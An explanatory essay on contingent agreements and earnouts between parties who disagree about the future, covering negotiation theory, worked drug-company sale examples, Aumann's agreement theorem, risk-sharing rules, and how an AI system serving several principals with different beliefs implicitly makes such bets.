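# Contingent agreements between parties with different beliefs, in negotiation and in the design of AI policies

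## How a disagreement about the future can make a deal possible

The terms of a contingent agreement depend on an event that is uncertain when the parties make it. Suppose a builder promises to finish an extension in two months and the homeowner doubts him. Neither has to persuade the other if the contract includes a 5% bonus for finishing on time and a 5% penalty for finishing late. The example comes from *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*, a teaching article from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, in which the MIT professor Lawrence Susskind describes such terms as "If this happens, then we do this or that" promises. When written as a contract, the agreement is usually called a contingent contract, and such contracts are common in company sales, professional sport, construction and executive pay. An AI system that acts for several people with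 different beliefs can also behave according to this kind of bargain, sometimes without anyone having intended it.

The Program on Negotiation's *What is a Contingent Contract?* distinguishes a contingency, which depends on an unknown future event, from a condition, which is entirely within the parties' control ("I will sign if you repaint the hall"). The builder's completion date falls between the two, since it depends on the weather and suppliers as well as on him.

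The other terms come mostly from decision theory. A party's *belief* is the probability it gives to an event. A farmer can believe there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and still hope for a dry day. A party's *prior* is its beliefs when it makes the agreement. If the farmer sells her hay on Monday and reads a new forecast on Tuesday, her belief changes, but her prior for Monday's sale does not. *Utility* is a number for how much a party values an outcome, and *expected utility* is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by the party's beliefs. If someone gives a week at the beach a utility of 10 and a week in the city a utility of 6, a booking they think is equally likely to be either one has an expected utility of 8.

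A party's *fallback* is what it gets if there is no agreement. For a job applicant with a second offer, it is that offer. Negotiators usually call this a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". An arrangement is *Pareto-optimal* when no alternative is better for one party without being worse for another, each judging by its own beliefs. If a child who likes only apples has a pear, and a child who likes only pears has an apple, the arrangement is not Pareto-optimal, since both would prefer to swap. The words "by its own beliefs" make no difference in this example, but they matter a lot when the parties disagree about what will happen, because a single arrangement can then look good to each of them for incompatible reasons.

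### A company that no fixed price can sell

Suppose a larger firm wants to buy a small drug company whose only product is awaiting a regulator's decision. The company is worth $100 million to the buyer if the product is approved and $20 million if not. If the seller keeps the company, it is worth $70 million to her with approval and $10 million without. Both care only about how much money they expect on average. The seller thinks approval has an 80% chance, and the buyer thinks it has a 30% chance.

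The seller's fallback is therefore worth 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58 to her, and she will not sell for less. The buyer values the company at 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 and will not pay more, so no fixed price is acceptable to both.

Yet the company should be sold, because it is worth 30 more to the buyer than to the seller if approval comes, and 10 more if it doesn't. Only their disagreement about the chance of approval prevents a sale at a fixed price. If they shared any forecast, some fixed price would suit them both. At 80% the buyer would pay up to 84 for a company the seller values at 58, and at 30% he would pay up to 44 for one she values at 28.

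Now let the buyer pay 25 at once and another 45 if the regulator approves.

| | With approval | Without approval | Average at the seller's 80% | Average at the buyer's 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the buyer | 100 | 20 | | 44 |
| Worth to the seller if she keeps it | 70 | 10 | 58 | |
| Price: 25 now, 45 more on approval | 70 | 25 | 61 | 38.5 |

The seller expects to receive 61, which is 3 more than keeping the company would be worth. The buyer expects to pay 38.5 for something he values at 44, a gain of 5.5.

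The contingent price is the same as a sale at 51 plus a side bet in which the buyer pays 19 more on approval and the seller gives back 26 without it. The sale alone would leave each side 7 worse off than no deal, because 51 is halfway between the buyer's 44 and the seller's 58. The seller expects to win 10 on the bet by her own forecast (0.8 × 19 − 0.2 × 26), and the buyer expects to win 12.5 by his. They cannot both be right about the odds, but each expects to win more than the 7 lost on the sale. The deal is possible because the seller thinks approval is more likely than the buyer does, so a payment on approval is worth more to her than he expects it to cost him. Slides for a course on MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of an athlete who thinks her team has a 60% chance of winning the title, while the club puts the chance at 10%. Each dollar of title bonus is worth 60 cents to her, and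 the club expects it to cost 10 cents.

Actual company sales follow the same pattern but are more complicated. In July 2010 the French drugmaker Sanofi-Aventis offered 69 dollars a share for the American biotechnology firm Genzyme, whose board refused. In *Bridging the Value Gap*, the lawyer John Haggerty writes that the board's main objection was that Sanofi undervalued a multiple sclerosis drug still in development, later sold as Lemtrada. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Contingency Contracts in Business Negotiations*, Genzyme predicted that the drug would take a quarter of a 13-billion-dollar market, while Sanofi estimated sales of about 700 million dollars a year.

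Sanofi and Genzyme signed in February 2011 at 74 dollars a share in cash plus a "contingent value right", a tradable claim on up to 14 dollars more. One of those dollars depended on approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by the end of March 2014. Another depended on Genzyme producing enough of two other drugs, whose manufacturing troubles the board believed it was fixing. The remaining 12 depended on Lemtrada's sales, at thresholds that rose from 400 million dollars to 2.8 billion. Most of the contingent money therefore depended on the quantity the parties disagreed about most. BioWorld later reported that, after a setback at the FDA, Sanofi expected to miss the approval date. By then Sanofi controlled the drug whose success would require it to pay more, which is a separate hazard.

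A contingent price resolves only the disagreement it addresses. Google included a large contingent element in its 6-billion-dollar offer for the internet company Groupon, but Groupon rejected the offer because it was worried about the delay an antitrust review might cause.

### The idea in negotiation theory

Howard Raiffa, a decision analyst at Harvard, gave the modern study of negotiation much of its structure in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). Game theory had studied bargaining among perfectly rational players, but Raiffa wanted to describe how "erring folks like you and me actually behave" (quoted in Tsay and Bazerman, *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation*, 2009) and to advise a negotiator who has to deal with them. His colleagues David Lax and James Sebenius developed the approach further in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986).

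Lax and Sebenius's particular contribution was to treat differences between parties as a source of value. In an essay adapted from a later book, they observe that the standard advice is to search for common ground, and argue that negotiators overlook this value. When Egypt and Israel negotiated over the Sinai, no boundary line satisfied both. But Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty, so a demilitarized zone under the Egyptian flag gave each what it valued most. Different forecasts can be just as useful. In their example, an entrepreneur is optimistic about her electronics company and a buyer is not, so the buyer agrees to pay a fixed sum now and an earnout later, which is due only if the company reaches stated targets. They credit Sebenius's work of 1980 and 1984 with the first systematic treatment of such differences. They add that the seller's willingness to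 accept an earnout may also reassure the buyer. This is a separate mechanism, because reassurance narrows the difference in beliefs, while a bet on the company's future depends on that difference.

Raiffa gives the fullest small model in *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, a 2003 companion to his last textbook. An oilman, George, is short of cash and seeks a speculator, Lloyd, as a partner. Their venture has five possible outcomes, from a dry hole that loses 70,000 dollars to a strike that earns 200,000. They agree on what each outcome pays but disagree on how likely it is. George puts the chance of the big strike at 10%, and Lloyd puts it at 5%. George sees a 13% chance that they will abandon the attempt after a bad seismic test, and Lloyd sees a 20% chance. They negotiate how to split the money under each outcome.

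Raiffa shows that a given set of splits may be inefficient, meaning that both men could do better by their own judgment. His probabilities make this easy to check if both men care only about average money. Suppose Lloyd gives George 1,000 dollars if there is a big strike, and George gives Lloyd 500 dollars if the attempt is abandoned. By George's probabilities, he gains 100 dollars and loses 65 on average. By Lloyd's, he gains 100 and loses 50. Both men expect to come out ahead, although nothing about the well has changed.

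In a footnote, Raiffa extends the model to disagreements about payoffs. If George and Lloyd disagree about what an outcome would pay, with one expecting 30,000 dollars and the other 50,000, the outcome can be split into two, one for each payoff. Each man then assigns zero probability to the version he rejects, so their disagreement is about probabilities and the same method applies. The sales thresholds in the Genzyme deal handled forecasts of different sizes in a similar way.

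Max Bazerman and James Gillespie brought the idea to general business readers in 1999. They complained that managers accept contingent terms in some areas, such as tying a chief executive's pay to the share price, but ignore or reject them elsewhere. They claimed that contingent contracts turn a difference of opinion into the basis of a deal, cancel out the negotiators' biases, reduce the advantage of the better-informed side, expose deceit, share risk, and give people a reason to keep their promises. They conceded that such contracts do not suit every deal.

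The first benefit is the arithmetic of the company sale, and it holds. The others need more care.

A contingent price spares the buyer from having to argue an over-optimistic seller out of her optimism, but the seller is still paid less if she is wrong. In *Speculative Contracts*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2005) treat pay that depends on results as a bet between parties with different prior beliefs, where others explain it as a cure for hidden slacking. They interpret the menus of contracts that an employer offers as a way to sort workers by their beliefs. On that account, one side can look for the other's biases and profit from them.

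The contingent price also moves risk from the buyer to the seller. At a fixed price of 51, the buyer of the drug company would end up either 49 ahead or 31 behind, but at the contingent price he ends up either 30 ahead or 5 behind. The seller would have had 51 for certain and now receives either 70 or 25. Given her forecast, she may gladly accept that risk, which is still smaller than the risk of keeping the company.

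A penalty for lateness is also meant to expose deceit, since an honest builder should be happy to accept it and a dishonest one will be reluctant. This is a good test of whether a builder is bluffing, but it doesn't protect a homeowner against a builder who knows more than she does. Guhan Subramanian, who teaches negotiation at Harvard, warns in the Program on Negotiation article that a sceptical homeowner may be misinformed, and pay a bonus for punctuality that was never in doubt.

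The most recent restatement, *Negotiation* (Bazerman, 2025), gives contingent contracts their own chapter and leaves the logic of the bet unchanged. The book mostly adds attention to circumstances. In slides for a talk at the Program on Negotiation, Bazerman starts from the complaints of students who found the general advice hard to apply in a supply crisis, over video calls, or across a cultural divide. He also lists the ideas that he thinks still hold after forty years, including knowing both sides' fallbacks and making a deal better for both.

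### Differences that look alike

Differences in forecast are easy to confuse with other differences that also let people trade, but each leads to a different kind of trade. The drug company example illustrates each one.

When two parties differ in risk tolerance, the one who tolerates risk better can insure the other. Suppose both sides gave approval a 50% chance. Keeping the company would then be worth 40 to the seller on average, but if it is everything she owns, she might prefer a certain 36. A buyer with a dozen other products is barely affected by the risk, so the sensible trade is a fixed price with no contingent payment. Different forecasts favor the opposite, a payment that depends on the outcome, so a seller who is both optimistic and afraid of ruin has reasons to want both kinds of deal.

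Differences in patience affect only when each party should be paid. If the seller has debts due this year and the buyer can borrow cheaply, she should get most of the early money and he should keep more of what arrives later, whatever either of them expects the regulator to do.

Private information is the difficult case. Suppose the seller's 80% rests on trial results that the buyer, who estimates 30%, has not seen. If the results would persuade him, she should disclose them. At 80% he would pay up to 84, so any fixed price between 58 and 84 would work. If she cannot disclose them, she can offer a warranty, a promise to return part of the price if the regulator refuses. The warranty can produce the same payments as a contingent price, but her willingness to offer it is evidence about the trial and should raise his estimate. A true difference in forecast remains after each side has learned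 what the other thinks and taken it into account.

### The same bargain inside an AI system

A *principal* is a person or organization that an AI system acts for, and a system may have several. The system's *policy* is a rule that specifies its action for every possible history of observations and actions, including histories that never occur.

Suppose the buyer deposits 70 with an AI system that acts for both sides of the company sale. The system's policy is to transfer 25 to the seller on signing, read the regulator's announcement, and then send the other 45 to the seller if the product has passed or back to the buyer if it has not. This policy is a contingent agreement, even if the system has no concept of a bet, because the system's actions depend on what it observes and the buyer and seller disagree about what it will observe.

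A deal based on different beliefs need not involve money. Two research groups might share a laboratory that an AI system schedules, under a policy that gives more instrument time to whichever group's method has produced better results so far. Each group expects its own method to win, so each may prefer this policy to an even split. They may adopt it as common sense, without noticing that they are betting their instrument time. Critch and Russell (2017) proved a more general result in *Servant of Many Masters*. When principals have different priors, a Pareto-optimal policy will in general shift weight towards the principal whose beliefs predicted the observations better, meaning that the system counts that principal's utility more relative to the others'.

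## Checking that the parties really disagree about facts

Neither a contingent price nor the shifting weights in Critch and Russell's result depends on why the parties' beliefs differ. If they differ because a word is ambiguous, or because only one side has read a report, the parties stake money or influence on something they could have cleared up by talking. So before they write any terms, they should separate the factual claim from the value claim, agree on what the words mean, exchange evidence, and then see whether their probabilities still differ. The order matters because people cannot usefully exchange evidence about a claim they understand differently.

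### Facts, values and words

Many disputes mix predictions with values. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Andrew Critch imagines two people arguing about whether the public should have privacy from AI systems. They can't bet on that question because no event could settle it. After some work, they find a prediction they disagree about. One thinks that people without a certain kind of privacy will end up distressed, and the other thinks they won't, so they can bet on that. How much distress would be acceptable in exchange for a useful service remains a question of values, which they have to settle by compromise or by trading, as Egypt and Israel did over the Sinai.

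A party's behavior often doesn't show whether it differs from the other side in its beliefs or in its attitude to risk. The economist David Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, describes this problem for bargaining in which a breakdown leads to an uncertain result, such as a strike or a lawsuit. A cautious bargainer with accurate beliefs and a pessimist who doesn't mind risk can have the same lowest acceptable offer. The drug company's cautious seller, who gave approval a 50% chance, might accept as little as 36 for certain. So might a risk-neutral seller who gives approval a 43% chance, since 0.43 × 70 + 0.57 × 10 is about 36. A buyer who only sees which offers the seller refuses cannot tell which of the two he is facing. He does better to ask her what the company is worth to her with approval, what it is worth without, and, separately, how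 likely she thinks approval is.

A prediction can seem clear and still mean different things to each party. Critch's two debaters may define distress differently, so that a racing mind and sweaty palms count for one but not the other. The buyer and seller of the drug company might both think that approval has a 30% chance within a year and an 80% chance eventually, in which case adding a date would end their dispute. The LessWrong forum post *spirits vs terms as arbitration norms* describes a man who taught a friend to say "peanut butter" in Portuguese, as *manteiga de amendoim*. A year later, the man bet his friend, at 20 to 1, that the friend could not remember how to say it by midnight. The friend answered *pasta de amendoim*, another phrase for the same food, and they had a heated argument because the bet's wording left open whether a different phrase would count.

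### Exchanging evidence

O'Reilly's *Truth 32. Contingent agreements*, a chapter from the handbook *The Truth About Negotiations*, recommends contingent terms for disputes that experts and research cannot settle because no relevant data exist or the parties disagree about what the data mean.

People tend to be bad at this check. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Are You an Overconfident Negotiator?*, negotiators' estimates are typically too precise, and during the negotiation they pay too little attention to information that should change them. Bazerman and Chugh, in *Bounded Awareness*, review evidence that negotiators are too optimistic about outcomes that favor them and overlook information in plain view. They also describe a study in which Fox and Tversky asked fans for each team's chance of winning the 1995 American basketball championship when eight teams remained. The eight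 answers added up to as much as 218%, apparently because fans who considered one team at a time found reasons for each to win. An athlete who gives her own team a 60% chance of the title can check that forecast by estimating every other team's chance too. If the total is far above 100%, some of her disagreement with the club is an arithmetical mistake.

### A bet that rational parties refuse

Under some conditions, exchanging evidence must eliminate the disagreement. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

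The proof starts with the set of situations that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. If her probability for the event is 80% whatever she has privately learned within that set, then the event's probability across the whole set is 80%. Likewise, if his is 30% whatever he has learned, the event's probability across the set is 30%. But with a shared prior the event has only one probability given that set, so the two numbers cannot differ.

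The drug company example shows how this undoes a bet. This time the buyer and seller share a prior of 50% for approval, and each then reads one confidential trial report. Her report is right 80% of the time and his 70%, their errors are independent, and both know this. Her report is favorable and his is unfavorable, so she puts approval at 80% and he puts it at 30%, as in the original example. The table covers 200 companies in this position, half of which win approval.

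| Seller's report | Buyer's report | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | Favorable | 56 | 6 |
| Favorable | Unfavorable | 24 | 14 |
| Unfavorable | Favorable | 14 | 24 |
| Unfavorable | Unfavorable | 6 | 56 |

Someone now proposes an even-money bet in which the buyer pays the seller 10 on approval and she pays him 10 on refusal. Based only on their own reports, she expects to win 6 on average and he expects to win 4. But she would accept the bet only if her report was favorable, and the buyer should take that into account. When her report is favorable and his is not, 24 of 38 companies (63%) win approval, so he would lose 2.6 on average and turns the bet down.

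Changing the odds can't make the bet profitable for both of them across those 38 cases, because a bet only moves money from one to the other. If she risks 12 to win 7, they both break even, and neither has a reason to bet.

The sale is still a good idea. At 63%, the company is worth about 70 to the buyer and 48 to the seller, so any fixed price in between suits both. Making part of the payment depend on approval would only leave the seller with more of the risk.

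Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the general version for markets in 1982. If traders dislike risk, share a prior and already hold a Pareto-optimal arrangement, new private information cannot give them a reason to trade, provided it is common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable. The drug company can still be sold because the starting arrangement, with the seller owning it, was not Pareto-optimal.

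*Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) models parties discussing whether a proposed bet is acceptable. The parties share priors, and it is common knowledge what each side could have learned, but not what it did learn. Under these assumptions, the discussion reveals enough private information to make the bet unacceptable.

### Why some disagreements survive

Critch accepts Aumann's theorem but thinks real people come nowhere near meeting its conditions. He told Filan that, on any reasonable account, a person's prior comes from genes, upbringing and culture, and forms before she meets most of the people she disagrees with. Filan suggested that a prior could instead mean a person's current way of forming beliefs, which she can improve through argument. Critch replied that someone who does this becomes a different reasoner, and that real people change their minds by thinking, without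 any new observation. If so, the parties need to compare their reasoning as well as their evidence.

Critch also doubts that disagreements are common knowledge. Filan objected that he often has disputes in which both sides know they disagree. Critch answered that they probably don't know what they disagree about. In his experience, further discussion always uncovers a confusion, a miscommunication or a difference in information, so both people had been wrong about the nature of the dispute.

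These replies have opposite implications for a contingent agreement. If priors really differ, both sides can expect to gain from a bet. If long disputes usually come from miscommunication, the bet may rest on a misunderstanding that an hour's conversation would have cleared up. Critch's "always" is a report of personal experience, and since talking takes time, the parties have to stop somewhere. They could sensibly stop once neither side's estimate is still changing.

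Critch and Russell's model assumes that the principals have already reached a persistent disagreement, and the AI system's policy takes their different beliefs as given. Critch told Filan that information-sharing was "completely missing from the paper", meaning the 2018 version, written with Nishant Desai. He said that a system should try to leave people's preferences undisturbed, but that people can inform one another and update their beliefs. He wants researchers to design ways for the institutions that govern powerful AI systems to share what they know, so that nobody loses influence just because they were uninformed.

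Parties can have both genuine differences in belief and private information, and they probably usually do. The economist Stephen Morris showed in 1997 that a party in this position will bet for or against an event if the odds are favorable enough, but will refuse both sides at the odds in between, provided that the evidence varies smoothly in strength. The gap between two forecasts may therefore be real but too small to support any bet.

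### A contingent offer as a test of sincerity

A seller has a reason to overstate her forecast, because a buyer who believes a high number will pay more. The buyer can learn more by offering her a choice. Suppose he offers either 40 in cash, or 12 now and 60 more on approval. A seller who believes approval is 80% likely expects 60 from the contingent terms and takes them. A seller who claims 80% but privately believes 40% expects only 36 from them, so she takes the cash. A seller gains by taking the contingent terms only if she believes approval is more than about 47% likely.

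Taking the cash is evidence that she was bluffing, but not proof, because a sincere but risk-averse seller might do the same. The buyer should still reconsider his own 30% estimate. If he pays 40 in cash, he loses money on average when the true chance of approval is below 25%.

If the seller's confidential report will become public before the deal takes effect, the parties can instead make the terms depend on the report itself. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) analyzes this kind of bargaining and describes equilibria in which the parties always reach agreement.

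Accepting contingent terms shows at most that a party believes its forecast. The belief may come from the other side, as when the owners of Auris, a maker of surgical robots, agreed to contingent payments after the buyer told them that one milestone was nearly certain. It may also come from overconfidence, which a test of sincerity would not detect. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Contracts for Agents with Biased Beliefs* (Sautmann, 2011), overconfident workers earned less than underconfident ones because they overestimated what a contract would pay them and employers adjusted their offers accordingly.

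The test is also unreliable when a party cares about a decision that its forecast will influence. In an example from *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill 2026), a manufacturer wants to expand its factory only if demand will be high, and it asks a division manager for a forecast. She wants the expansion anyway, for the budget and staff it would bring, and the firm doesn't know how much she wants it. The firm can pay her according to how accurate her forecast turns out to be. But Cowgill proves that if two managers could each hold any belief about demand, and one is keener on expansion than the other, no payment scheme based on the forecast alone can keep both of them honest while letting the forecast affect the decision.

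This is because an honest manager's expected payoff changes with her belief at a rate that depends only on the difference between what the firm pays her under high demand and under low demand. Both managers face the same payments, so the gap between their payoffs must be the same at every forecast. That gap equals the difference in how much they want the expansion, multiplied by the chance that the firm expands, so the chance of expansion must be the same at every forecast too. This holds however small the difference between the managers is. The firm can do better by asking the manager about her stake as well as her belief, although it may have to pay extra to get honest answers to both.

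### Whether negotiators find contingent agreements

Even when their forecasts still differ after all these checks, the parties may not think of betting on the difference. Kray, Lind and Thompson (2005), in *It's a Bet!*, argued that people are most likely to construct a contingent agreement when they treat the negotiation as a shared problem and explore ways to build on their differences. They expected this to happen less often when a negotiator's concern for the relationship was out of balance with the pressure of being accountable for the result. Two experiments that manipulated both factors supported this prediction. In the first, participants negotiated a deal that left room for joint gains, and the researchers recorded whether they constructed a contingent agreement and how much they gained together. The second replicated and extended the findings with a written scenario. The first is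 stronger evidence because its participants had to come up with the agreement themselves.

Choi (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Contraho*, studied how negotiators redefine what they are bargaining over, either by splitting an issue into parts or by adding new ones. In a laboratory experiment with 114 undergraduates, attention to concrete details helped negotiators reach agreements that did this. Another experiment, with 96 students, suggested that switching between the details and the larger picture is useful. Neither experiment tested contingent terms, but the emphasis on detail is relevant here because a bet on the future has to name a specific event.

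Training can help, depending on how people study the examples. In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner gave teams two cases that illustrated the same negotiating principle. Teams that compared the cases were more likely to use the principle in a new face-to-face negotiation than teams that analyzed them separately, who did no better than untrained teams. In related experiments by the same group, where the principle could be a contingent contract, people who compared the cases were two to three times as likely to use it. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) explain that comparing examples makes their shared structure easier to notice. Someone who has compared a builder's bonus with a drug company's earnout can more easily see that a contingent agreement could also settle an unrelated dispute.

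## Setting the size and form of the stakes

Once parties find a forecast on which they really differ, they must still decide how much should depend on it and in what form. The theory about the amount began with insurance. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, studied how insurers divide risks among themselves. In 1968 the economist Robert Wilson extended the analysis to syndicates, groups whose members share the proceeds of a joint decision and may disagree about the probabilities.

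### The sharing rule

Suppose two risk-averse parties will divide some total, and the division may depend on the outcome. For each outcome s they choose x₁, the amount party 1 receives, and x₂, the amount party 2 receives. When both receive something in every outcome, the agreement is Pareto-optimal if, in each of them,

w₁ · p₁(s) · u₁′(x₁) = w₂ · p₂(s) · u₂′(x₂)

Here p₁(s) is the probability that party 1 gives to outcome s, and u₁′(x₁) is party 1's marginal utility, the extra utility it would get from one more dollar when it already has x₁. For a risk-averse party, marginal utility falls as x₁ grows. The weight w₁ is positive and the same in every outcome. The symbols on the right mean the same for party 2.

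The rule holds because parties who value promises differently can gain by trading them. A promise of one more dollar in outcome s is worth p₁(s)u₁′(x₁) to party 1 today. Suppose party 1 values a dollar on approval of a drug three times as much as a dollar on refusal, while party 2 values them equally. Party 2 can then promise a dollar on approval in return for two dollars on refusal, and both are better off. As they repeat the trade, party 1 gets richer on approval and poorer on refusal. Its marginal utilities change, and the rates at which the two parties would exchange approval dollars for refusal dollars get closer. Once the rates match, no further trade helps both. The ratio of party 1's valuation to party 2's is then the same in every outcome and equals w₂/w₁.

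If the parties have the same beliefs, p₁ and p₂ cancel, and the rule describes ordinary insurance, with the more risk-tolerant party carrying more of the risk. If their beliefs differ, each party receives more in the outcomes it considers more likely than the other party does, even when the total is the same in every outcome.

The rule doesn't determine the weights. As *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) explains, every choice of weights gives another Pareto-optimal arrangement. Borch concluded that the parties have to negotiate, because a market in which everyone takes the price as given will not in general reach one.

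### An example with logarithmic utility

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of a party's money adds the same amount of utility, and marginal utility is 1/x. The rule becomes w₁p₁/x₁ = w₂p₂/x₂, so party 1's share of the total is

w₁p₁ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂)

Suppose the weights are equal, party 1 gives an event an 80% chance, and party 2 gives it 30%. If the event happens, party 1 gets 0.8/1.1, or 72.7% of the total. If it doesn't, party 1 gets 0.2/0.9, or 22.2%.

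The table compares this division with three others. The last two columns give the certain share that each party, given its own beliefs, would accept in place of each division.

| Division | Party 1's share if the event happens | Party 1's share if not | As good to party 1 as a certain | As good to party 2 as a certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sharing rule, equal weights | 72.7% | 22.2% | 57.4% | 56.8% |
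| Half-sized bet | 61.4% | 36.1% | 55.2% | 54.9% |
| Sharing rule, party 1 has double weight | 84.2% | 36.4% | 71.2% | 41.9% |

Both parties prefer the equal-weight rule to an even split whenever their beliefs differ. Party 1's gain in utility is the average, by its own beliefs, of the logarithm of the ratio of p₁ to the two parties' mean probability, and that average is then always positive. Doubling party 1's weight also gives a Pareto-optimal division, but party 2 would refuse it if its fallback were half of the total. Fallbacks therefore limit which weights the parties can agree on.

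A bet gives the same numbers. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyzes bettors who follow the Kelly criterion. They choose the stake that makes their wealth grow fastest over many bets, which is equivalent to having logarithmic utility. If each party starts with half of the total, the odds settle at their average belief, 55%. Party 1 then stakes 55.6% of its money on the event, and party 2 stakes 45.5% of its money against it.

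Cautious gamblers often stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as moving one's belief part of the way towards the market's and then placing the full Kelly bet. The half-sized bet in the table is right for parties who moved to 67.5% and 42.5% after learning the odds. It also suits parties who suspect that some of their disagreement is a mistake, and it still gives them most of the gain.

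Risk tolerance matters as much as the difference in beliefs. Gollier (2003), in *Collective Risk-Taking Decisions with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, shows that a party's exposure to a disagreement should be proportional to its tolerance for risk. A party that would only just accept an even chance of winning $10 million or losing $5 million has a tolerance of about $10 million. Suppose both parties have that tolerance at every level of wealth, and the total they share is the same whether or not the event happens. If party 1 thinks the event is 80% likely and party 2 thinks it is 30% likely, their beliefs justify paying party 1 about $11.2 million more if it happens than if it doesn't. If party 2's tolerance is only $2 million, the difference falls to $3.7 million, and a higher tolerance for party 1 could raise it only to about $4.5 million.

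Wilson also asked when a syndicate choosing among ventures behaves like one person with one set of beliefs. It does when two parties have logarithmic utility and equal weights, as *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) illustrates, and the group's belief is then the average of theirs. The parties above could judge any joint venture as if the event had a 55% chance, and deal with their disagreement through the sharing rule. If one of them had a square-root utility function instead, no single belief would describe the group, because the belief that fits changes with the amount of money.

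Wilson claimed that parties with different beliefs can act as one person only if each party's share in each outcome is a linear function of the total. In a published correction, *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) showed that linear shares are sufficient but not necessary.

### Why the stakes need a cap

A risk-neutral party values every dollar equally, so two such parties with different beliefs have no reason to stop trading until they have staked everything. With equal weights, party 1 takes everything if the event happens and party 2 takes everything if it doesn't, so party 1 expects 80% of the total and party 2 expects 70%. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) proves the equivalent result for a prediction market, where a trader who maximizes expected money stakes all of it whenever the price differs from the trader's belief.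 Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that someone who keeps betting this way will almost certainly go bankrupt eventually.

The buyer and seller of the drug company were both risk-neutral, so their preferences gave them no reason to settle on a payment of 45 on approval. If they cut the price at signing by 5 and added 10 to the payment on approval, the seller would expect to gain 3 and the buyer 2. They could repeat this change until the buyer paid nothing at signing and 95 on approval, and the seller would then get nothing for her company if the regulator rejected the drug.

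Something else has to limit the stakes. She may need cash now, he may be unable to borrow 95, or either may doubt a forecast enough to want a smaller bet. Large stakes also change how hard people work for or against a result, which is another reason to limit them.

### How much company buyers and sellers stake

Earnouts show how much of the price actual buyers and sellers are willing to make contingent. In *Earnouts in M&A* (2026), Rahul Chhabra of the consultancy Charles River Associates examined purchases of private companies that included an earnout. In 2025, the median earnout was a smaller share of the price in larger deals.

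| Total price | Median share of the price paid as an earnout |
|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 39.2% |
| $10–50 million | 32.7% |
| $50–100 million | 27.8% |
| $100–500 million | 27.6% |
| Over $500 million | 20.0% |

Chhabra attributes this to buyers knowing less about small companies. He adds that some buyers in small deals may be short of cash and use the earnout partly to pay later. The differences between industries fit the sharing rule better. Earnouts made up about 28% of the value of these deals in health care, where forecasts of trials and approvals can differ widely, and about 7% in consumer staples. In a survey that Chhabra cites, 92% of investors rated closing a valuation gap as an important or very important reason for an earnout, and 82% said the same of protection against overpaying.

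Most sales have no earnout. SRS Acquiom represents sellers after a deal closes, and its *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) reports earnouts in 24% of 2025 deals outside life sciences, compared with 78% of sales of biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies. Seyfarth's *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2026) found earnouts in 19% of mid-sized deals, and two-thirds of those earnouts were between 10% and 50% of the price. Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026) puts the median earnout at 34% of the payment at closing, which is about a quarter of the maximum price and close to Chhabra's figures.

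Sellers usually collect much less than the maximum. SRS Acquiom found that life sciences milestones that had come due paid 19% of the dollars at stake. Outside life sciences, 59% of the earnouts had paid something, but together they had paid only 21% of their maximum, though some may still have had time to run. A seller who negotiates as if her earnout had an 80% chance of paying should ask why she expects to do so much better. Payouts may be low because buyers forecast better than sellers, or because buyers did little to reach the targets once they ran the companies.

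### Choosing the form

The sharing rule also helps to set the form of the payment, which should match the disagreement. One milestone payment is enough for a yes-or-no event, but for a quantity the rule gives a sliding scale, with a different share at each level. Suppose a seller puts the chances of low, medium and high sales at 20%, 30% and 50%, and a buyer puts them at 50%, 30% and 20%. With logarithmic utility and equal weights, the seller should get 28.6% of the total if sales are low, 50% if they are medium and 71.4% if they are high.

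A sliding scale that pays the seller more for higher sales, as an ordinary earnout does, would be wrong if she and the buyer agreed about average sales but she was surer of them. It would make them bet on the average, which they agree about. Suppose she gives low, middle and high sales probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and he gives them 30%, 40% and 30%. Her shares should then be 25%, 66.7% and 25%, so that she is paid most when sales land in the middle, the outcome she predicts with more confidence than he does.

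| Form | How it pays | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone payment | One sum if a stated event occurs | The parties disagree about a yes-or-no event |
| Sliding scale | More as a measured quantity rises | They disagree about how large the quantity will be |
| Penalty | A deduction for missing a promise | One party made the promise and largely controls the result |
| Warranty | A refund if a stated fact proves false | One party knows more about a fact that is already settled |
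| Performance fee | A share of the gain | They disagree about how much one party's work will add |

Among the earnouts in 2024 deals outside life sciences, SRS Acquiom (2025) found that 65% used revenue as a measure and 13% used earnings.

A contract with a penalty can produce the same payments as one with only a bonus. A builder with a price of $100,000, a 5% bonus and a 5% penalty receives either $105,000 or $95,000, as he would with a price of $95,000 and a bonus of $10,000. But the homeowner can withhold a bonus, whereas she may have to recover a penalty from a builder she has already paid. A penalty can also grow with the length of the delay. One reader of the Program on Negotiation's article on contingent contracts charged his builder $250 for each day of delay, because he wanted the new room ready before his child was born.

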